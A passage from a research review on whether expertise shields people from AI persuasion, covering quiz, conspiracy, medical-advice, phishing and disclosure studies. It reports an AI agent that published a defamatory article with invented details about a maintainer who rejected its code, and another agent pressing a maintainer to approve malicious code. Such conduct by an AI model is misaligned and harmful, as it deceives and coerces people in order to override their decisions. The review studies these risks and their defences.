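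Claude therefore misled people on about one in five of the questions they would otherwise have got right. That is well below the 38% to 48% of confident students who gave up a correct answer when they had no feedback. Payment may explain part of the gap, but the quiz was also easier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an older model, and the quiz takers knew the help "may or may not be helpful".

### How the influence faded

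Claude and DeepSeek both became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders stayed about the same. On the first question, people were about 13 percentage points more likely to follow Claude than a human persuader. This gap shrank by about one point per question, which would leave roughly four points by the tenth.

The share of people who followed Claude fell by 1.6 points per question when it argued for a wrong answer, but did not clearly decline when it argued for a right one. People followed Claude 72.6% of the time before they had kept at least 80% confidence in a correct answer while it argued against them, and 60.5% of the time afterwards. Part of this drop could arise because confident people are harder to persuade anyway, but then the same drop should appear with human persuaders, and it did not.

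Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount the AI after seeing evidence that it was unreliable. Both models also repeated the same rhetorical patterns much more often than humans did, which may have made their tactics easier to recognise. But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they saw the correct answers. The quiz had easier questions and gave people more rounds in which to notice a problem, so they had a better chance of recognising a false argument themselves.

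If so, knowledge may help in a way that measuring the effect of a single argument misses. After one claim that she knows is false, an expert can start to doubt the rest. But the quiz takers' experience suggests that this doubt builds slowly, so in a single short exchange the AI may persuade her before she notices an error. Jones and colleagues likewise found that trust in the AI was high from the first conversation and mainly fell after that, so trust doesn't need time to build.

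### Arguing for conspiracy theories

People may give up an answer about balloons because they don't care much about the subject. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested beliefs that matter more outside the laboratory in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about, then discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

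| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the model was on average about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. But large shifts toward the truth were more common. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. However, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them.

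These participants had chosen theories they neither believed nor rejected, and their average starting belief in the first experiment was 55 out of 100. Bayes' rule allows the largest shifts near the middle of the scale, where people also have the least knowledge to argue back with. The result agrees with the physics experiments, in which the truth had almost no advantage among people who were 50% confident but an advantage of about 17 percentage points among those who were 90% confident. A structural engineer who has studied the collapse of the World Trade Center would start much closer to zero on a theory about it, and the experiments don't show how far the model could change her belief.

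The false beliefs were easy to reverse. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, belief also fell after the correction, to 3.2 points below its starting level. However, the correction came straight away and included an admission of deception, which may have reduced belief as much as the rebuttals did. Someone deceived outside an experiment might never get an admission or a rebuttal. Even before any correction, the change in belief did not fully carry over into what participants were willing to say. When they wrote mock social media posts, the arguments against conspiracy theories made the posts considerably more accurate, while the arguments for them had little effect.

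Telling the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced its power to promote the theories by almost two thirds but barely affected its power to debunk them. Of the claims standard GPT-4o made when promoting a theory, 22.8% were clearly false, compared with 5.9% when it was given the instruction. This seems to contradict the British political experiments, in which a model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive than one told to use facts. The difference is probably due to the subject. Most policy debates have facts on both sides, so a persuader gains little by inventing more, whereas few facts support a false conspiracy theory, so a persuader limited to them soon runs short of material.

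This is good news for an experienced audience, because subject knowledge is best at catching false claims. But catching them wouldn't remove the whole effect. Even when the model had to be accurate, it raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points, probably in part by choosing true facts that made the theories look plausible.

The instruction protects people only if whoever runs the model wants it to be accurate. A model that refuses to promote the theories is a stronger safeguard. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost always refused, but standard GPT-4o tried to promote them in 97% of conversations, so a determined persuader might only need to choose a different model.

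## Doctors given wrong advice by an AI

Medicine is a good field for testing experts on their own subject, because doctors have verified expertise and the cases researchers choose have right answers. Researchers can give doctors wrong advice from an AI and count how many follow it.

Nobody in these experiments argued with the doctors. The AI made some of the errors itself, and the researchers planted the rest. Whether an error is accidental or deliberate, a doctor who reads a confident, well-written but wrong diagnosis has to notice it using what she knows about the disease and the patient. The results therefore help to show how well skill protects people when a fluent source is wrong.

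These studies are a poorer guide to how doctors would respond to an AI that was trying to persuade them. The advice did not adapt to the doctor, and there was no follow-up if she rejected it. A persuader could have asked why she disagreed and answered her objection. On the other hand, these were test cases, and doctors might check more carefully when a mistake could harm a patient.

### Doctors with training in AI

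Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

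Other doctors then scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating doctors' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

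These averages include the three cases in which both groups received the same good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the difference in the other three cases was twice as large, at about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the preferred diagnosis. Consulting the AI was also optional, and only about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the flawed advice had no effect on the doctors who didn't consult it, it lowered the reasoning scores of those who did by about 40 points.

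However, the comparison group had correct advice, which may have raised its scores. The doctors given wrong advice might therefore have scored less than 40 points higher without an AI. Suppose doctors get 70 cases in 100 right without an AI, 85 with correct advice and 55 with wrong advice. The gap in the trial would be 30 points, although the wrong advice lowered scores by only 15.

The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial's abstract does not compare junior doctors with senior ones. But these doctors were still far from immune to wrong advice after 20 hours of training that included practice in criticising a model's answers.

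A later trial suggests that many of the mistakes were avoidable. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with training in AI diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of its advice based on three other language models. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They had no more medical knowledge, so at least part of the problem was that doctors did not know when to use the knowledge they had. However, the cues depend on having other models that don't make the same error.

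### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In the best-known experiment on automation bias among doctors, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images. They believed that an AI was suggesting a grade for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions without using a language model or any other AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

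| Radiologists | Number | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that wrong suggestions reduced inexperienced radiologists' accuracy by three quarters and very experienced radiologists' accuracy by a little under half. Experience helped, but radiologists needed a lot of it, since the moderately experienced group did only slightly better than the beginners. The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average.

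The group was very small, with only five people, but their scores were close together, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points. That gives a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 57% for their accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. Even 57% would be a fall of 25 points.

As in the trial in Pakistan, the comparison is between right and wrong advice, so the falls include any benefit the radiologists got from correct suggestions. The simulated AI was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. This could have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work with a system that is nearly always right.

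*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a smaller study that did compare radiologists with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both ways. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, they found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The AI had only left part of an image unmarked, without arguing for a wrong conclusion. If this result holds up, it can be easier to misdirect an expert's attention than to change her opinion. But the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, so 39% is not an estimate of performance in ordinary screening.

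These effects may have little to do with the advice coming from an AI. The same review describes an experiment in which doctors received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Doctors may give weight to any adviser who seems competent, which is usually sensible.

### How much experience protects

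The strongest evidence that training protects doctors comes from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty trainee radiologists in Turkey read 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, written by ChatGPT-4 Turbo and checked by two specialists. Each report came with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk and a short interpretation. In about half of each trainee's cases, the estimate was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

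The ten trainees in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check, in 77.3% of cases with a sound AI estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. In cases of cancer, where the misleading estimate was too low, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The ten trainees in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a placement in breast radiology, saw their accuracy fall from 90.7% to 89.3%, or one extra mistake in 75 decisions. They seemed to recognise the bad estimates. Their median confidence in the AI was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the junior trainees.

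Surprisingly, trainees with a few years' experience resisted the wrong advice almost completely, while radiologists with 15 years' experience did not. This is probably because the trainees read written reports. Someone had already described the lump as, say, irregular, so a trainee who knew what that meant only had to notice that a low risk did not fit. A radiologist looking at a mammogram first has to decide whether the lump is irregular, and a suggestion can influence that judgement too. Expertise may therefore protect people best when the facts are clear and only the conclusion is wrong. However, each group had ten people, so the trainees' near-perfect resistance could also be partly luck.

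Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found similarly encouraging results with many more doctors. They asked 153 primary care doctors, with six years of practice on average, to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. An AI suggested a diagnosis, and some of the doctors also saw an explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Wrong suggestions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy. By contrast, when 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles, a wrong suggestion lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points on its own and by 21.1 points with a written explanation.

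In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study by Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu explains that an expert can check an explanation against what she already knows. Someone with less experience may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence.

This is plausible, but the result for doctors is weaker than it looks. Their task was so hard that without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, which left few correct answers for bad advice to change. If a doctor replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, the figures stayed the same. The doctors also seem to have been reluctant to follow the AI in general, which may explain some of their resistance to its bad advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but with its help their first choice was right in only 33%.

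To separate the effect of experience from that of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the same photographs to 320 medical students. They called a participant "deferential" if she got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. The deferential share was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13). However, each person saw only two or three cases that the AI got wrong. A doctor who ignored the AI and had an accuracy of 11.5% would have about a three in four chance of missing them all and being counted as deferential. The measure therefore does not separate deference from ordinary ignorance, which is also more common among students.

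Experience may affect which AI advice doctors accept more than how much the AI influences them overall. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* describes a test on diagnosing ear infections in which a made-up AI was right 86% of the time. Overall, the AI influenced the most experienced doctors as much as it did the least experienced. But medical students were the most likely to accept its advice when it was wrong and to ignore it when it was right, followed by the least experienced doctors.

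### Reasons, lists and citations

A persuader supplies reasons as well as a verdict, so it matters whether reasons make wrong advice harder to resist. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this on 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real patients from scans and a short description. Some worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms, with its mistakes left in:

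- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning
- a ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification

When GPT-4 gave a single wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation, the radiologists' answers matched it 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was correct. When it gave step-by-step reasoning, their answers matched the wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, so the detailed argument was no more convincing.

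The students in the physics experiments, by contrast, gave up correct answers far more often after a conversation than after a one-line hint. Perhaps this is because the radiologists could check the reasoning against the scan, while few of the students could check an argument about physics. But the students' AI was also trying to mislead them and could answer their objections, so the difference may come from the conversation as much as from their lack of expertise.

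The ranked list misled radiologists far more often. They gave its top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong. GPT-4 put the wrong diagnosis first in seven cases, and in three of them the right one was further down the list. Doctors are trained to work through a list of possible diagnoses, so seeing a list may make them think somebody has already considered the alternatives.

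These percentages don't measure only the influence of the advice. Some radiologists would have made the same mistake without it, and GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format, so the errors at the top of the lists may just have been more tempting.

Radiologists followed wrong AI advice about as often when it came with step-by-step reasoning as when it didn't. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors to catch errors, because radiologists who received it were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, but this benefit probably came mostly from accepting correct diagnoses more readily. Explanations also gave little protection in an earlier experiment by Jabbour's team. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a biased AI cut clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a difference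 that could have been chance.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded each doctor's answer before showing the AI's, to separate mistakes caused by the AI from mistakes the doctor would have made anyway. The 46 participants worked in dermatology, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. They each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answers of an AI system called CORA, with extracts from medical guidelines and textbooks, and could change their answers.

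In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctors gave up their correct answer in 17 of these, or 35% (95% confidence interval 22% to 49%). This is probably the clearest estimate of how often specialists abandon a right answer after a single piece of wrong advice, although the sample is small. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong, so the doctors may have been less alert than someone who expects to be misled. Chanda and colleagues found that doctors at every level of experience became more accurate with CORA, but did not report whether senior doctors were better at resisting its mistakes.

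The doctors also judged whether each extract supported CORA's answer. They gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one extract did, and in 2 of 25 when they thought none did. No source could have properly supported a wrong answer, but Chanda and colleagues suggest that extracts about the right disease or drug looked like proof.

If so, checking the source, which normally protects experts, can make them easier to mislead. A doctor who sees a relevant passage from a textbook may feel that she has verified the answer. But the researchers did not control which extracts seemed supportive, and the doctors rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing might have read the extracts more generously. An experiment would have to attach good and bad citations at random to show whether they make an answer more convincing.

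### When giving way is reasonable

It would be unfair to treat all 17 of those changes of mind as lapses. There were 171 decisions in which the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right, compared with the 48 in which it was the other way round. So when exactly one of them was right, it was CORA in

171 ÷ (171 + 48) ≈ 78%

of cases. A doctor who knew only that CORA disagreed with her should have bet on CORA. In practice the doctors were selective, accepting its advice in 64% of the cases where it could correct them and 35% of those where it could mislead them. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But CORA itself was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so they would have done better still by following it every time. They lost more by rejecting good advice than they gained by rejecting bad advice.

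*ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023) found the same willingness to change in 50 American doctors who answered questions about a patient with chest pain. Their scores rose by about 18 percentage points after they read or requested advice from GPT-4. But *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a later trial in which access to GPT-4 made little difference. Doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

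An expert who wants to benefit from good advice therefore has to accept some risk from bad advice. A gatekeeper in the AI-box games could refuse everything and lose nothing, but a doctor who rejects all of an AI's advice will misdiagnose patients it could have helped. This gives a manipulator an opportunity that the games did not. Someone who tampered with a usually accurate system could exploit the trust doctors had developed from its correct answers.

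Asking doctors to decide before they see the AI's advice might reduce the risk. In the study by Xu and colleagues, among doctors who received written explanations, the share of deferential doctors was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's suggestion first. However, the order made no clear difference to final accuracy, and the measure of deference has the weakness already described.

### Doctors who saw evidence that the AI was wrong

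Doctors eventually find out how some of their patients fare, which ought to expose bad advice. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether this feedback does so. They asked 105 doctors, with an average of 13.1 years' experience, to treat 60 fictional patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were false, since 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors learned the outcome after each decision.

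The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

The doctors were therefore almost exactly right about the patients for whom the AI had predicted a weaker effect, and wrong about the rest. The number of untreated patients may explain this. A typical doctor left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, enough to see how many recovered on their own. She followed the AI's advice and left only about three of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so she missed most of the evidence that could have shown the advice was wrong.

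The disease was invented, so the doctors could not use their medical knowledge, and the experiment tested only how they learn from results. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the doctors still failed to realise it. Unlike the quiz takers who learned to distrust Claude, the doctors had only the outcomes as evidence, and the AI's labels had influenced which outcomes they saw.

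## Deceptive messages to trained staff and software maintainers

Phishing messages deceive people into doing something unsafe, such as opening a harmful link or typing a password into a fake website, so their successes count as manipulation. Unlike a doctor reading an AI's diagnosis, an employee clicking on a link in an email may not realise that she is making a decision. The message works if she fails to notice for a few seconds that something is wrong, so the sender doesn't need to change her opinion.

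Getting someone to act on a deceptive message is often easier than persuading them. People who disagree with an argument tend to look for its flaws, but a message about ordinary business gives them nothing to disagree with, so even a champion debater might never start to argue back. Some actions are harder to get, such as approving a change to a widely used program, because the reviewer normally has to read the change first, which gives them a reason to look for problems.

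### Click rates for AI-written messages

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, randomly assigned 101 people, recruited mostly through university flyers and mailing lists, to receive one of four kinds of email. Of those sent an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet tailored to each person, and 56% for AI emails that a human could correct. A year earlier, several studies had found that AI needed human help to match experts. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same experiment, so its results also describe a model from 2024.

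Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 70%, and the experts could have been considerably better or worse. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI wrote one for each person. The participants were fairly easy targets, since they had signed up for marketing emails and nobody had warned them about phishing. On the other hand, 41 of the 101 neither clicked nor claimed their reward within a week, and some may never have opened the email.

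*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger and warier group, 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of the university's regular security training. A week before the first emails went out, they received training materials and a notice that simulated phishing was coming.

| Type of email | Click rate, 101 volunteers | Click rate, 7,741 employees |
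|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.7% (AI), 4.1% (human) |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI, with human corrections | 56% | not tested |
| Written by a human expert | 54% | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues report that tailoring emails with AI almost tripled the click rate. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because they could tailor emails only to employees with information about them online, while most of the generic emails went to employees without any. Among 600 employees who had information online but received generic emails, roughly 6% clicked. Compared with that group, tailoring raised the click rate to 10%, which is a clear increase but less than a doubling.

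The human expert, a senior security researcher, worked from the same online information under a strict time limit and got 24 of 99 employees to click. The AI's click rate was much lower, at 10%, but the team used small models that ran on its own computers, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The researchers therefore regard 10% as a lower bound on what an attacker with better models could achieve. The AI still got more clicks in total, 330, because it could write to thousands of people at less than three cents each.

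The human-written emails also did worse at the university than in the earlier experiment (24% against 54%). This suggests that the warning and training explain part of the AI-written emails' fall from 54% to 10%, and that the weaker models explain another part. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say how much each factor contributed.

Employees with the longest online profiles clicked on tailored emails only 6.3% of the time, about half as often as other employees. Many of those with the longest profiles may be senior academics used to unsolicited invitations. But this is only weak evidence that experience helps, because they were not significantly better at avoiding generic emails, and Czybik and colleagues found signs that the AI had written weaker messages to them.

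Only 19 people completed a survey after clicking. Those who received a tailored AI email said they felt very little pressure. If that is typical, employees who have learned to watch for urgency and threats would find little of either in these emails.

### Training hospital staff

Most large organisations teach their staff to recognise phishing, which amounts to giving them persuasion knowledge. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. They did not study AI-written messages in particular. Over eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees, randomly divided into five groups, received a simulated phishing email about once a month. Employees in four groups saw a training page whenever they clicked, while the control group saw an error message.

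The trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on one about their Outlook password and 30.8% on one about the organisation's vacation policy. Employees who had completed a longer, mandatory annual security course in the past month were about as likely to click as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

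The 1.7-point difference may understate what training can do for someone who pays attention. Employees saw a training page only after they had clicked, so the average includes many who had never seen one. More than half of visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed the training in only 24% of visits.

Employees who had completed an interactive page were 19% less likely to click on a later email than those who had received interactive training without completing it. Careful people may be more likely to finish the training, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because employees who completed the non-interactive pages did no better afterwards, and those who completed several did worse.

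Training may even increase clicks on phishing emails. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a study of about 14,000 employees at one company, those offered voluntary training after a mistake clicked 3,593 times, while those not offered it clicked 3,087 times. The study did not establish why. Perhaps the training page made people think that the company had protected them from a real attack, or that its security systems would catch the next one.

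At the hospital, the average email fooled about 13% of recipients, but 56% of employees clicked at least once in the eight months. If everyone had been equally likely to click on any given email, the figure would have been about 65%. Some employees were therefore more cautious than others, but few were reliably safe. Hundreds avoided seven emails and then clicked on the eighth. If 10% of staff click in a single test, many of the other 90% would probably have clicked on a different message, or on the same one on a busier day.

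### Pressure on software maintainers

Open-source maintainers have more relevant expertise than most office staff. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source program, and its maintainers decide whether to accept it. In July 2026, an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing pressed a real maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, but according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), several attempts in the tests failed only narrowly, and because people were vigilant.

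An earlier case, from February 2026, involved public shaming. Scott Shambaugh describes it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a tool for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month, and an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make it faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human who understands the code to be involved, and because the maintainers had set this task aside for new programmers to learn from. The agent then published an article accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. It had looked up his past work and personal information, and the article presented some invented details as fact. Willison (2026), a software developer, gives the same sequence of events.

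Shambaugh did not give in to the pressure. He calls the attack "ineffectual", though he believes it "would be effective today against the right person". The agent later apologised. The maintainers also decided the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth the trouble, so they would not have accepted the code anyway.

The article influenced onlookers more than it influenced Shambaugh. In a follow-up post, he estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its article. He knew why he had closed the proposal and which details were false, while the commenters would have had to investigate to find this out. His knowledge probably helped him, but he also had a personal reason to reject an attack on his character, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of expertise.

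The AI may not have acted alone. An anonymous person who claimed to run the agent said they had neither told it to attack Shambaugh nor read the article before it appeared. In a later post, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The article may also have been a complaint about his decision rather than an attempt to reverse it.

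These two cases show that AI agents have put pressure on experienced maintainers, but they don't provide a success rate. Even in a random sample, two failures in two attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 78%. The cases are also unlikely to be a random sample, because maintainers can write about the deceptive proposals they spot but may never learn of the ones they approve. This selective reporting could hide the persuader's successes, whereas in the AI-box games it could make the persuader look better than it is.

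### Rules that don't depend on noticing

Shambaugh did not have to out-argue the agent, because his project already had a rule that excluded its proposal, however polite or brilliant the agent was. Technical safeguards can work in a similar way. According to HR Dive, the researchers in the hospital study recommend two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password, and password managers that work only on the correct website. A password manager checks the site's address, so a convincing email does not affect it.

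Czybik and colleagues likewise consider technical controls the most reliable protection. They recommend limiting what each account can do, so that one mistake does not expose the whole organisation. Their research institute, BIFOLD (2026), advises organisations to assume that attackers will eventually get into some accounts.

Detecting the messages automatically is harder. The university's commercial spam filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails from the experiment. Language models may do better. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious various emails were, it identified 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 is too few to show that the model would be practical in an office, because a filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18.

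A second reviewer is another possible safeguard for code or payments. If a deceptive proposal fools each reviewer one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, it will get past both one time in a hundred. In practice their mistakes will overlap, because a change that looks harmless to one expert will often look harmless to another. The second reviewer helps most if she checks the code without first reading the message that persuaded her colleague.

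None of these studies directly compared such procedures with personal scepticism. The reasons for relying on procedures are that training changed people's behaviour very little and that a password manager works the same way when its user is busy. But people can override many procedures. A maintainer who feels guilty about rejecting a newcomer can make an exception, and a manager can approve an urgent payment without the usual second signature. A rule therefore protects best when the person who receives the message cannot waive it alone.

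## Audiences warned that an AI is trying to persuade them

Warning people is cheaper than changing an organisation's procedures, but it doesn't always work. The German university warned its staff a week before its phishing test, and a tenth of those who received tailored emails still clicked. In persuasion experiments, people read the warning just before they talk with the AI, so the warning has a better chance of working.

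The effect of a warning depends on its content. Telling people that the author is an AI makes almost no difference to how much they change their minds, but telling them that the AI is trying to persuade them roughly halves that change. Warnings about bias have mixed results.

### Labels that reveal an AI author

Some lawmakers want labels on AI-written text, partly in the hope that people will read it more critically. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

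Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than 18%. The label had no detectable effect on persuasion even though most people noticed and believed it. Of those who saw it, 94.6% thought an AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label.

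People who knew more about the policy or had more experience with AI did not react differently to the label, but older people's views moved about 3 points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human. The word "expert" may have given the AI some authority, and attitudes to AI may have changed since the 2024 experiment.

Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the label made no difference because the messages relied on evidence and logic, which can convince people whoever presents them. They expect labels to have a larger effect on personal, human-sounding appeals. On the Reddit forum, for example, a label would have exposed the invented personal histories. Labels do seem to matter for pictures, which are good evidence of an event only if they are real photographs of it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief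 in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 SD.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment that appears to contradict the result for text. People judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI instead of a human. But people can rate an argument poorly and still move towards its conclusion, so these ratings are weaker evidence than a measured change of opinion.

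### Disclosing the intent to persuade

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking with an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this kind of disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive, and whether disclosing the chatbot's purpose reduces its persuasiveness more (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*).

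They recruited 1,500 British adults and randomly divided them into three groups:

- *No disclosure* (509 people): an ordinary chat window.
- *AI label* (494 people): a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat, and a banner during it.
- *Label and intent* (497 people): the same card, with a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to hide that aim. The card also gave the position it would argue for and quoted part of its instructions. The banner repeated that it was trying to change their opinion.

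Each person then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a version of GPT-5.6 about one of 60 policies. The researchers chose policies on which AI had been fairly persuasive in the earlier British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and gave the model the same instructions to persuade with facts and evidence. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign. The model had no information about which card a person had seen, so it could not adjust its arguments to the card.

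Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 points when the chatbot was labelled as AI, and 6.3 points when people were also told it was meant to persuade them. About half of the original effect remained even with that warning. After adjusting for starting views, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that disclosing the intent reduced the shift by 6.83 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). The label alone changed the shift by only 0.06 points, and the data make an effect of more than about two points in either direction unlikely.

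In this experiment the label gave people almost no new information. Even in the group that saw no label, 98% said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 30% remembered seeing a label. But Gallegos and colleagues found no effect even when the label was new information to many readers, so this can't be the whole explanation. People seem to care less about whether they are talking to an AI than about what it is being used to get them to do.

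Those who knew the chatbot's intent also argued back more. They rated their own counterarguing 0.49 points higher on a seven-point scale than the group with only the label did. In the chats, 15.5% of them explicitly disagreed, for example by saying they were not convinced, compared with 7.5% of those with only the label and 7.1% of those with no disclosure. Those who knew the intent also found the conversation more manipulative and the chatbot less likeable, but were not significantly angrier. This fits Friestad and Wright's theory that people resist once they recognise an attempt to persuade them.

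However, the experiment doesn't prove that counterarguing caused the resistance. People rated how much they had counterargued after giving their final opinion, so those whose opinion hadn't changed may have remembered arguing more than they did. The disagreements people wrote in the chats are better evidence because they came before the final opinion, but most people wrote none.

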